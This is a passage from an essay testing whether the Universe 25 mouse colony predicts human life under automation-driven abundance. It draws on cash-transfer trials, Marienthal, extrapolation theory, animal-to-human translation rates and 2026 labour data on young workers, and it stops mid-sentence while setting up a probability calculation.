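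Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because husbands and wives shared a household income but spent their days very differently. Many of the women had also lost factory jobs, but cooking, washing and children still filled their days. The men had lost their wages, their main occupation and their standing as breadwinners, so the comparison doesn't show whether they needed something to do or needed other people to recognise what they did.

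The researchers had no comparison village and no survey from before the factory closed. Austria was also in a depression, so the villagers had little hope of finding work elsewhere.

### Income, occupation and status

People in Marienthal lost their work and most of their income together, while people in the cash trials gained income and could still work. The seemingly conflicting results about what happens to people who don't have to work therefore come from different situations.

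| Case | Income | Paid work | Other people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas | Rose by about 40 percent for three years | Available | Mostly without payments |
| Kenyan villages | Rose, with a promise of 12 years | Available | Also receiving payments |
| Swedish lottery winners | Rose, sometimes by a lot | Available | Mostly without prizes |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | Rose permanently | Available | Tribal members also paid |
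| Marienthal | Fell sharply | Almost none | Mostly unemployed |
| Post-scarcity, if jobs disappear | Secure | Little or none | In the same position |

None of the real cases combines a secure income with a lack of paid work, so neither the trials nor Marienthal can show whether such a society would be happy or miserable. To predict what it would be like, we would need to know how much the loss of money, activity and status each contribute to the harm of losing a job.

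Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested the effects of work and money separately in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Among 745 Rohingya refugees, they gave some paid work, gave others the same weekly amount without work, and gave a control group neither. Paid work improved mental well-being, especially men's, but money alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for no pay. Refugees in a camp have few other things to do, so work may matter less to people with gardens, clubs and the freedom to travel.

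Status can matter even when money and activity hardly change. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that Germans who went from unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with their lives, although they had no job before or after. This is probably because other people no longer expected them to work.

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a social position and regular activity, as well as pay. Replacing lost wages restores only the pay. People can find the rest elsewhere, but the men of Marienthal mostly did not, even though they had the time.

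These findings support part of Gioia's worry about lost vocations, but not the claim that ease is the problem. The refugees who benefited most from working had very hard lives, and the unemployed Germans felt better when they entered a status that demanded less of them.

### Paying everyone, and raising children on the payments

Giving more money to 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas hardly changes prices there, but giving it to everyone may raise prices until people can buy little more than they could before. In 2010 Iran began paying everyone a fixed monthly sum to replace fuel subsidies. According to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, the payment was above subsistence level at first, but inflation very quickly eroded its value.

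Cash transfers do not inevitably cause inflation. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices near the Kenyan villages, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. GiveDirectly is paying as many as 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, reports economist Dennis Egger's finding that each dollar from such programs generates about $2.50 of local activity over 30 months, with only marginal price increases.

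In Kenya and Malawi, however, outside donors supply the money, and people can spend it on goods from elsewhere. A country that pays its own people has to get the money from taxes, borrowing or new currency, and someone has to produce what they buy. In a post-scarcity economy, machines would produce it. Prices might then stay low for food and clothes but still rise for things that machines can't make more of, such as houses with a sea view.

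Norms could also change when everyone is paid. Someone who stops working in Dallas today may feel ashamed, and most of his friends are busy during the day. If nobody had a job, the shame might disappear and his friends would be free, but the clubs and friendships that people now form through work might disappear too. Statisticians cannot adjust a trial's result for norms that none of the participants lived under, the way they can for a population with a different mix of ages or incomes.

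Effects on children are the hardest to study. In the Illinois and Texas trial, Miller and colleagues found no effects on children's health. Vivalt and colleagues report that parents spent more on their children but also noticed more stress and developmental difficulties in them, perhaps because the parents were watching more closely. The trial also lasted only three years, a small part of a childhood.

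The Cherokee results are the most encouraging because the research followed children to age 30 and, for some families, into the next generation. But the children in the original study were already about 12 to 16 when the payments began. They also grew up around adults who worked, and their schools prepared them for jobs. To find out whether people could fail as the last generation of Universe 25 did, researchers would have to find children whose parents and neighbors had secure incomes but no jobs, and follow them for about 20 years, into adulthood.

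## When evidence from animals or small groups carries over

Anyone who wants to predict life in a society with secure incomes and no jobs has to use evidence from other settings, such as a mouse colony or a three-year trial of cash payments. Toxicologists routinely use rats to work out which chemicals cause cancer in humans, and economists routinely use a trial in one city to predict what a policy will do in another. Philosophers and statisticians have tried to say when such inferences are sound, and medical researchers have counted how often they succeed.

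### Which similarities count

In an argument by analogy, someone compares a familiar source with a less familiar target, lists features the two share, and concludes that the target probably has some further feature of the source. For example, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He inferred that they might have inhabitants too.

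The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) presents Reid's argument in a two-column table like those the philosopher Mary Hesse used in the 1960s. Each row shows whether the source and target are alike in some respect, and each column shows how the features of one of them are connected, for example whether having a moon has anything to do with having life. A row can contain a known similarity, a known difference or an open point, which is a feature of the source that nobody has yet established in the target. The argument always tries to infer one of the open points.

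Here is how part of such a table might look for the argument from mice:

| | Universe 25 | A post-scarcity society |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Food without work | Food without work |
| Known difference | No way out of the pen | Usually somewhere else to go |
| Open point | Too few social roles, according to Calhoun | Unknown |
| Feature to infer | Young adults stopped breeding | Unknown |

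Counting the similarities between two cases and subtracting the differences doesn't show whether a finding carries over, because some similarities are irrelevant to the finding. For example, swans that match in color often gather in groups. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as": if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But that similarity has nothing to do with flocking, so it gives no reason to conclude that lines of equal length gather in groups.

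A similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Although today's freezing Mars is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, because it was warmer and cold makes life harder.

Hesse therefore set three conditions. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation. The second condition seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its color and its crooked path. He knew of no causal link between these features and electricity's attraction to metal points, but he correctly predicted that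 points would attract lightning too. He recognized that the analogy didn't prove this, and called for an experiment.

The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps the most useful parts of Hesse's conditions. He requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred feature, which can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so there must be no known difference that would break it.

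The discovery of the painkiller meperidine shows how this works. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. Meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine, so Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain. The chemical structure and the curled tail were relevant similarities because both were connected to the way morphine acts, unlike, say, the color of the powder. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that he was right.

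Bartha's first requirement is the hardest for the argument from mice to meet, because the free food in the top row of the table is a relevant similarity only if abundance ruined the colony. If Calhoun's explanation is right, someone has to settle the open point about roles before the comparison supports any conclusion.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about its target. Even if he is right, a writer can use Bartha's demands to work out which facts to look for.

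### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Relying on facts about the target seems circular. To know that rats are a good model of humans for some poison, researchers seem to need to know how the poison affects humans. But if they already know that, they don't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. He proposed a way out in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

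Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that certain molds produce on food. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxin to find out, so they had to decide whether humans respond to it more like rats or like mice.

They compared the stages between eating the poison and getting cancer, which in simplified form are:

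$$\text{exposure} \rightarrow \text{metabolism} \rightarrow \text{DNA damage} \rightarrow \text{mutation} \rightarrow \text{cancer}$$

Mice, rats and humans all began to break down aflatoxin in a similar way. In the next phase of metabolism, mice were very effective at making it harmless, but rats and humans were not. In rats, a product of aflatoxin attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, and human cells in a dish developed the same mutation. The rat was therefore a better model for humans than the mouse. Human samples also contained more of the damaged DNA than rat samples did, which suggests that the danger to people is at least as great as to rats. Trott points out that this comparison would be fairer if both sets of cells had come from a dish.

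With this poison, rats are more like humans than like mice, even though they are much more closely related to mice. Evidently, a result doesn't necessarily carry over between two species just because both are mammals, or even both rodents.

Steel calls his method *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the whole chain of causes in the animal, then check the target species only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Late stages are especially informative. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only through DNA damage, any important difference at an earlier stage will change the damage. Researchers who find the same damage in human cells can therefore conclude that the earlier differences don't matter much, without tracing each one. This inference fails if aflatoxin can also cause cancer by a route that bypasses the stage they checked.

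Calhoun thought that, late in Universe 25, young mice failed to breed because their mothers had driven them out before they learned to deal with other mice. Anyone applying this to people could start by checking whether children grow up less able to form friendships and families in places where adults have few social roles. If they don't, a close match with the earlier stages of his explanation would matter little.

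Steel's method has a serious limitation for predicting the future. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether one had caused the other. It is harder to predict what will happen when people encounter something new.

Khosrowi considers a plan to give away bed nets that protect people from malaria. The nets worked in one region because people hung them over their beds, but people in another region might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, no existing statistics will show how people would use one, and handing some out to learn this would mean running the experiment that the extrapolation was supposed to replace. Researchers can still test parts of the causal chain, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes. They can also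 ask people what they would do with a net, although people often misjudge their own future behavior.

Predictions about a society without jobs are of this harder kind. Researchers could study single stages, such as how soon early retirees find new social roles, but they cannot yet observe how all the stages fit together.

Hesse and Bartha use different vocabulary from Steel, but Guala (2010) argues in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* that their approaches are similar in spirit and that Steel's is more detailed. He also suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing, as Franklin's did.

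### Adjusting a trial for a different mix of people

Extrapolation is easiest when two populations respond to a treatment in the same way but contain different mixes of people. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average in this example, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the correct result is

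$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the treatment, and $do(x)$ means that researchers give it to people instead of observing who happens to get it.
- $y$ is the outcome, such as recovering from an illness.
- $z$ is a characteristic that affects how people respond, here their age group.
- $P$ is a probability in the population that researchers studied, and $P^*$ is a probability in the population they want to know about. The vertical bar means "given".
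- $\sum_z$ means adding up the results for every value of $z$.

Researchers multiply the probability of the outcome in each age group in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population, then add up the products. The same method works for averages.

Here is an invented example with a cash payment. Suppose the payment leads students to work 4 hours less a week and everyone else to work 1 hour less. In a trial where half the participants are students, the average reduction is 2.5 hours. In a country where 20 percent of people are students and 80 percent are not, it would be

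$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6 \text{ hours}$$

Anyone who applied the trial's 2.5 hours to the whole country would overstate the reduction by more than half.

The adjustment can go wrong if researchers adjust for the wrong characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a trial that records language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, the two cities could have the same mix of ages but different language skills, and no adjustment would be needed. If the payments might persuade some people to become students, researchers should use each person's student status from before the payments began, because the formula assumes that the treatment doesn't change $z$.

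A harder problem is that the same kind of person may respond differently in another place. Khosrowi expresses this by writing the effect of a treatment as $b + gW$. In the invented example, $W$ is 1 for a student and 0 for anyone else, $b$ is 1 and $g$ is 3, so students work 4 hours less and everyone else works 1 hour less. Suppose that students in the second country don't have jobs, so they have no hours to cut. For them $g$ is $-1$ and the effect is zero. The true average reduction is then 0.8 hours, half of what the adjustment predicted. Researchers could not detect this mistake from the share of students in the second country.

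The formula also requires a measured effect for every kind of person in the target population. The cash trials did not measure the effect on people who live where there are no jobs, and in a society without jobs, the entire result would depend on that missing measurement.

The same gap separates mice from people, because if $z$ is the species, a mouse experiment provides no results for humans. To bridge the gap, researchers would need to measure something in both species that accounts for every relevant difference between them. For a poison, this might be how fast the liver clears it. It is hard to say what they would measure for the effect of plenty on family life. The treatment and outcome would also have to mean the same thing in both species, and a mouse that stops courting is not obviously doing the same thing as a man who loses interest in his career. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that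 if two populations might differ in every mechanism, nothing learned about one can be applied to the other.

### When a change alters the society around it

A trial can also mislead when the policy it tests changes the conditions that made the policy work. Steel's example, which Trott quotes, comes from the anthropologist James Scott's account of a Malaysian village. A government irrigation project let the villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both rich and poor gained.

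But two crops left little time for each harvest, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire field workers, so poor villagers lost wages. Landowners had also held feasts for the whole village, paid bonuses and made allowances for bad harvests, partly to be sure of having workers when they needed them. Those customs declined once machines did the work.

A trial on a few fields could have measured the extra rice accurately and missed all of this. Landowners would still have needed workers for their other fields, so they would have had reason to keep holding feasts. The loss appeared only when machines replaced workers throughout the village.

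A *small-scale social analogy* is an inference from a town, a trial or a special group of people to a whole future society. Such an analogy can be too optimistic, as the village shows, or too pessimistic. If a trial had given a telephone to only one household, the telephone would have seemed useless because there would have been nobody to call.

### How often animal results hold in medicine

Medical researchers often test the same treatment in animals and then in people, so they can count how often the results carry over. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) drew on 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. It separately examined 281 treatments first tried in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent had reached a randomised trial, and 5 percent had received approval.

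The 5 percent figure does not mean that animal results are wrong 95 percent of the time. Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) argues for replacing animal experiments but accepts that treatments can also fail because of a lack of money, manufacturing problems or badly designed trials.

Ineichen and colleagues also report "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and people. This figure is a ratio of how often the two kinds of study had positive results, not the chance that a treatment that works in animals will work in people. Among the treatments they compared, 79 percent of animal studies were positive, compared with 62 percent of human studies and 50 percent of randomised trials, which are more rigorous.

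The ratio was lowest for mental health, at 0.60, and none of the 16 older mental health treatments had been approved. The numbers are small, but mental health is the branch of medicine closest to questions about withdrawal and purpose.

Results for acute injuries such as burns and spinal cord damage are similar. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,257 rodent and rabbit studies of treatments and found that 20 percent led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose later history they could follow, only three (3.6 percent) were the first of their kind to win approval for the injury studied in animals. Another 29 won approval for something else, and 15 clearly failed in trials. All 83 came from studies that had led to human trials, so the success rate among all treatments tried in animals was presumably even lower.

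Poor experiments explain some of these failures. Only 18 percent of the injury studies clearly used an adequate method of randomly assigning animals to groups. Sueur reports that more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. Because careless studies often exaggerate, these smaller effects may better predict what will happen in people, though Sueur takes them as a sign that better experiments won't solve the problem.

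Animals are more useful for detecting harm. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 182 drugs. A drug that was toxic in animals had a 43 percent chance of also being toxic in people, compared with 14 percent for a drug that was not toxic in animals. An animal test therefore can't settle whether a drug is safe, but harm to people is about three times as likely after a bad result as after a good one.

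The choice of animal matters too. *Six decades of evidence* cites a well-known comparison by Olson and colleagues that found 71 percent agreement between human toxicities and animal tests overall, 63 percent for non-rodents alone and 43 percent for rodents alone. Some human problems are rarely recorded in animals, which can't report feelings such as hopelessness. In Liu and Fan's own data on 7,565 drugs, psychiatric problems made up 5.4 percent of the side effects that people had from conventional drugs, but less than 1 percent of those recorded in animals.

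Researchers still have good reasons to use animal models in medicine. They can repeat an experiment with a control group, they often know which organ or molecule a drug acts on, and they know roughly how often a given type of test has been wrong. Most importantly, they usually test a promising result from mice in people before doctors rely on it. Sueur found ten works that defended animal research in response to the 5 percent figure, and all of them limited their claims to particular fields or called for reforms. Some critical care doctors, for example, argue that cells in a dish can't reproduce an illness that affects several organs at once.

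In a few cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts animal evidence alone that a drug works, because researchers can't ethically expose people to threats such as anthrax. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that scientists must understand reasonably well how the threat does harm and how the drug prevents it. They must also show the effect in more than one species that they expect to respond as humans would. The FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* allows a single species if it is a sufficiently well-characterised model. The drug's safety must still be tested in humans.

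### The debate over analogies about AI

People who write about the dangers of AI often rely on analogies, and some of them disagree about whether they should. Matthew Barnett argues in *Against most AI risk analogies* that writers are much stricter with comparisons they dislike. Those who worry about AI readily explain why it isn't like a toaster or Google Maps. Barnett quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who says that people wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas developers don't produce AI systems that way. Barnett accepts this but asks whether the popular comparison with chimpanzees, which are at the mercy of more intelligent humans, is much better.

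*Analogy bank for AI safety* defends analogies by explaining what a useful one has to do. In its example, someone argues that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because both might do more harm than good. No two things are alike in every way, so the argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the ways that matter. The post also accepts Barnett's warning about mistaking analogies for the main support of an argument.

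The two positions are compatible, as the cigarette example shows. Governments regulate cigarettes because researchers showed that smoking kills people, which gives someone who doubts that AI is harmful no reason to change their mind. Someone with good evidence that AI is harmful can argue from that evidence directly. The analogy then makes the argument easier to follow by showing that regulation is a normal response, but it adds little support.

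Barnett's complaint about double standards applies to animal colonies too. A writer who dismisses a study of contented, well-fed rats because rats aren't people can't rely on a study of miserable, well-fed mice without naming a relevant difference between the two, as Cotra did for Google Maps.

### Seven standards for borrowed evidence

These accounts and success rates suggest what to do before using an animal colony or a small human trial to predict a society's future.

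1. Name the cause that the researchers manipulated. If every animal in an experiment had free food, nothing in it shows what would have happened to the same animals without free food.
2. Require repetition, preferably by another team and with another strain or species. A result that disappears when someone changes the strain of mouse is unlikely to hold for humans.
3. Show the mechanism in people. This doesn't require tracing every step, but someone should have checked at least one stage where humans and the animals could easily differ.
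4. List the differences that matter. Humans differ from mice in countless ways, and the ones to list are those that could break the supposed link between cause and result. Fur is irrelevant, but being able to move to another town may not be.
5. Choose comparisons by a rule fixed beforehand, because a writer who searches freely will almost always find a supportive experiment. One such rule would be to include every published study in which rodents had unlimited food for at least a year, whatever happened to them.
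6. Allow for scale. Ask what employers, neighbors and governments would do differently if everyone were in the position of the people in the trial.
7. Prefer direct human evidence. If researchers have already measured the effect of a cause on people, a result in mice should hardly change the estimate.

A writer who wants to persuade a government to change its plans should meet most of these standards, but one who only wants to suggest a research question doesn't have to.

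The standards can also conflict. The cash trials provide direct evidence about humans, but only about people who could still work. An animal experiment might come closer to testing the relevant cause, but in a different species. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. The aflatoxin researchers faced a similar choice between human statistics confounded by hepatitis and rat experiments free of that problem. They made progress by using both, and by studying human cells to find out whether the rat results were relevant to people.

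## The abundance argument tested premise by premise

Writers who cite Universe 25 agree that the colony failed, but they name at least five different causes. Each cause leads to a different argument about people, and evidence against one argument may not count against the others.

| Argument | Premise about the mice | Premise about people | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Plenty destroyed the colony. | Automation will give people plenty. | Automation will destroy human society. |
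| No struggle | The mice declined because nothing challenged them. | Automation will remove the challenges in people's lives. | People will lose their purpose. |
| Too few roles | Far more mice grew up than there were social roles for. | Automation will remove roles faster than people create them. | Human society will break down. |
| Relaxed selection | Mice with harmful mutations survived and bred. | Easy conditions let people with such mutations do the same. | Human populations will decline. |
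| Density | Too many mice lived in one pen. | People will live ever closer together. | Crowded human societies will break down. |

Anyone who makes one of these arguments also has to assume that the cause would affect people as it affected mice.

### Abundance without a hungry colony for comparison

Diamandis and Kotler come closest to blaming abundance itself. 叫我以实玛利 quotes their book, in Chinese, as concluding that an environment without scarcity may have destroyed the ability to adapt. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that abundance leads to collapse when it comes without meaning.

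Food was plentiful from beginning to end, which makes it harder to blame abundance but doesn't rule it out, because a constant cause can do its damage late. A tap running at a steady rate floods the floor only once the bath is full. Abundance could likewise have harmed the mice through something that built up over many months.

Most obviously, the number of mice built up. To find out how plenty affected them, Calhoun would have needed a second colony with scarce food, which he didn't have. A hungry colony would probably have stayed small and might never have collapsed. That result would show that plenty contributed to the collapse, but perhaps only by letting the population grow. To show that plenty also did harm in some other way, he would have had to keep both colonies the same size.

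If abundance harmed Calhoun's mice only by increasing their numbers, people should worry about it only where it makes the human population grow. In rich countries the opposite has happened. By the end of its fastest growth, Calhoun's colony had more than three young for every established adult, while in Japan people over 65 outnumber children under 15 by more than two to one.

Rich countries' populations also boomed before births fell, but this doesn't show that those countries are just further along the same path as the mice. On Calhoun's account, the mice stopped breeding after a glut of young adults had wrecked the society in which the next generation grew up. A surplus of young people can't explain why women in Japan have fewer children now than when young adults were plentiful, because young adults there have been getting scarcer for decades.

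### Life without struggle

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Need to Uplevel Human Mindset & Objectives* (2024), a summary of a talk by Diamandis, begins, "By our nature, humans need challenge." He points out that people soon stop playing a game that is too easy, and he thinks they are happiest when life is "just challenging enough".

This view of people is sensible, and it implies that a life can be too hard as well as too easy. By Diamandis's standard, the lives of the young males in Universe 25 seem to have been too hard, since at least 470 young mice competed for about 61 places, or nearly eight for each. He would expect some males to stop competing under those conditions, as they did.

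He could narrow the claim to struggles against nature, since the mice never had to search for food or escape predators, and perhaps fighting one another was no substitute. But the founders and the 150 established adults didn't face those struggles either, and they bred very successfully. The colony provides no evidence that its young males would have coped better with their rivals if they had also had to search for food.

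People who worry about the effects of comfort can make a stronger case from human examples than from Calhoun's mice. PJ Media's *The Age of Abundance Is Coming* (2026) uses the example of food. In the West, food became so cheap and plentiful that famine disappeared, and obesity rates more than doubled in a generation. The article argues that people tend toward excess when survival takes no effort or discipline, and that a future with plenty of everything could be "rich in goods but poor in meaning".

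Obesity is good evidence that plenty can harm people when they have an unlimited supply of something they evolved to crave. It is much weaker evidence that plenty takes away people's purpose, since people who gained weight didn't generally stop working, marrying or raising children. The harm also depends on what becomes cheap. Unlimited lentils, for example, would probably have done less damage.

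PJ Media proposes giving every citizen an inheritable share in what the machines produce, instead of a monthly government payment. Owners would have more bargaining power than people who depend on officials for their income. But an investment account that grows by itself offers little challenge, so the proposal addresses the worry about dependence better than the one about purpose.

### Relaxed selection and density

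Woodley of Menie and colleagues argue that relaxed selection lets harmful mutations persist, and that a few carriers could be enough to disrupt a whole society. Selection on people has probably weakened. For most of history about half of all children died before five, but in rich countries very few do now.

The premise about mice is the weak one, because the colony had too few generations for new mutations to explain its collapse. The argument also has little to do with automation. Medicine and sanitation have been saving children's lives for more than a century, and would continue to do so whether or not machines took over people's jobs.

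Ed Coll, who wrote an introduction to an online copy of Calhoun's paper in 1996, based the argument on density. He imagined Kauai, the Hawaiian island where he lived, as a paradise with free housing, food and water. He then asked at what point density would turn it into a living hell if more and more people moved there.

The most plausible answer is the point where people could no longer avoid unwanted contact. But people who had moved to Kauai could presumably leave, and automation might even help. If robots could build cheap houses almost anywhere, people would have more room, and those without jobs wouldn't need to live near an office.

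### Too many people for too few roles

Calhoun's own explanation was that too many adults competed for too few social roles. Of the five explanations, it is the closest to what automation might do, and it doesn't assume that comfort is harmful. Applied to machines, the argument goes like this.

1. A society breaks down if it has far fewer social roles than adults who expect to fill them.
2. Machines will take over many of the roles people have now, beginning with jobs.
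3. People will not create enough new roles to make up for the loss.
4. So automation could cause human society to break down.

Ted Gioia of The Honest Broker comes close to this version when he worries about lost vocations, though he blames the mice's trouble on a lack of challenges. Calhoun applied only the first premise to people, and only to those who could fill a role and expected to have one.

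A human society, unlike a mouse colony, can avoid meeting the condition about expectations by changing what its young people expect. Few 75-year-olds feel shut out for lacking a job, because nobody expects them to have one. The violence that Calhoun predicted isn't inevitable, even among mice. Withdrawn females moved to less popular nest boxes higher up and, unlike withdrawn males, were not violent.

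In the pen, competition for roles grew because so many young mice survived. Among people it would depend on several things at once:

$$\text{competitors per role} = \frac{\text{young adults}}{\text{vacated roles} - \text{roles taken by machines} + \text{new roles}}$$

Suppose that 1,000 people retire in a city each year and, after a long period of low birth rates, only 800 young adults come of age. If machines take over 300 of the vacated jobs, about 1.1 young people compete for each of the remaining 700. If people also create 150 new roles, there are 850 openings, enough for everyone. Competition would be as fierce as in Universe 25 only if there were about 100 openings. Machines would have to take about nine in ten of the vacated jobs, and people would have to create no new roles.

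Low birth rates therefore protect people from a shortage of roles. A society could lose many jobs and still have far fewer competitors per role than the mice had. But nobody knows how many competitors per role it takes to cause serious trouble in either species.

The calculation also suggests that longer lives might resemble Calhoun's experiment more than free food does. Calhoun made roles scarce by removing the usual causes of death, and Diamandis and Kotler include longevity research among the breakthroughs they expect. If older people stayed healthy and kept working, so that only 500 of them retired each year, the same city would have 350 openings for its 800 young adults, or 2.3 competitors for each. Longer lives wouldn't have this effect if people spent the extra years in retirement.

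A shortage of roles should hurt newcomers most, since adults who already have a place can hold on to it. Young people's first jobs are therefore a better guide than layoffs to whether automation is starting to create such a shortage.

### Young workers in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others:

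$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

By the same measure, the gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they fired more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young people appeared mainly in occupations where AI is used to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where workers use AI to complement their work. Workers who already had jobs generally kept them while newcomers found fewer openings, as we would expect if roles were scarce.

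Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from experience. If they are right, young people who can't get a first job also lose a chance to gain the experience that would protect them later.

But about half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, where some of these young people may have found work. A graduate who planned to write software but became a paramedic still has a social role. In the firms studied, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent below its November 2022 level, although employment had grown in every older age group.

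AI may not have caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Unemployment figures are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. The rate had not jumped, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but don't meet the usual definition of unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but such people had not become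 significantly more common either. These findings are consistent with the payroll results if young people who couldn't get one kind of job took another.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed:

- **Canada.** *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Some of the trends they found were older than widespread AI, and recent ones could also reflect the end of the pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States.
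- **France.** The national statistics office, Insee (2026), reports signs of falling employment in computer programming over about two years, although the sector's output was rising. It expects the adjustment to affect young people entering the labor market. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms from early 2026, in which firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.
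- **Ireland.** Gizmodo quotes a government report that found, as in the American payroll data, that AI had mainly affected hiring and entry rather than displacing existing workers.

This evidence gives some support to the premise that machines take over roles, at least beginners' roles in certain occupations. It does not test the premise that a shortage of roles makes a society break down. To test that, researchers would have to follow the young people who missed out on those roles and see whether they withdrew from their friends or were less likely to form families.

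### Whether people will create enough new roles

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has sketched what an economy might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In his sketch, people invent new roles, which is one reply to the role-shortage argument.

People have often created new kinds of work when something became abundant, and mice can't, so this difference could make the mouse results irrelevant to people. PJ Media points out that music, video and software became almost free to copy, and that industries then grew up around attention, curation and community.

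Some workers already have jobs that AI created. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labeling data for it. But a young person who has never been hired cannot have lost a job, so the survey could miss the people the payroll study found to be falling behind.

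Machines that make workers more productive don't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Kotler and Diamandis expect that one person will be able to do what once required a team. Suppose that AI lets one architect do the work of two and the price of a house design halves. If customers then order twice as many designs, there is still work for every architect. More generally, if productivity rises by a factor of $a$ and prices fall by the same factor, the number of jobs is multiplied by

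$$a^{\,e-1}$$

Here $e$ is the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. When productivity doubles, an elasticity of 1.5 means 41 percent more jobs, while an elasticity of 0.5 means 29 percent fewer.

This calculation assumes that every design still needs an architect. If AI can design houses alone, new customers create work only for machines. New occupations may not create work for people either, because a machine that can do every existing job may also be able to do new ones. Past inventions are a less reliable guide if this happens, since a power loom could not do any of the new jobs that people found after it replaced weavers.

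Krier's reply is therefore most convincing for roles in which people specifically want another person. A choir wants human singers, and parents may want their children's football coach to be someone they know. People can also create more of these roles by forming more groups, as a large school does when it starts a second team.

Still, a role counts only if other people recognise it, and free time alone doesn't bring that recognition, as the unemployed men of Marienthal discovered. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* raises concerns about people's sense of self-worth when machines can outwork them, but predicts that many will look for new spiritual, creative and communal purposes. Both could happen in the same town, with some people thriving as volunteers and musicians while their neighbors stay at home.

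### What the mice add to the human evidence

Suppose someone already knows about Marienthal, the young workers in the payroll study and the paid-work experiment in Bangladesh. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that, if machines take most jobs, many young people will withdraw from social life and never form families. Let $H$ be this prediction, and let $E$ be the collapse of Universe 25, which she has just learned of.

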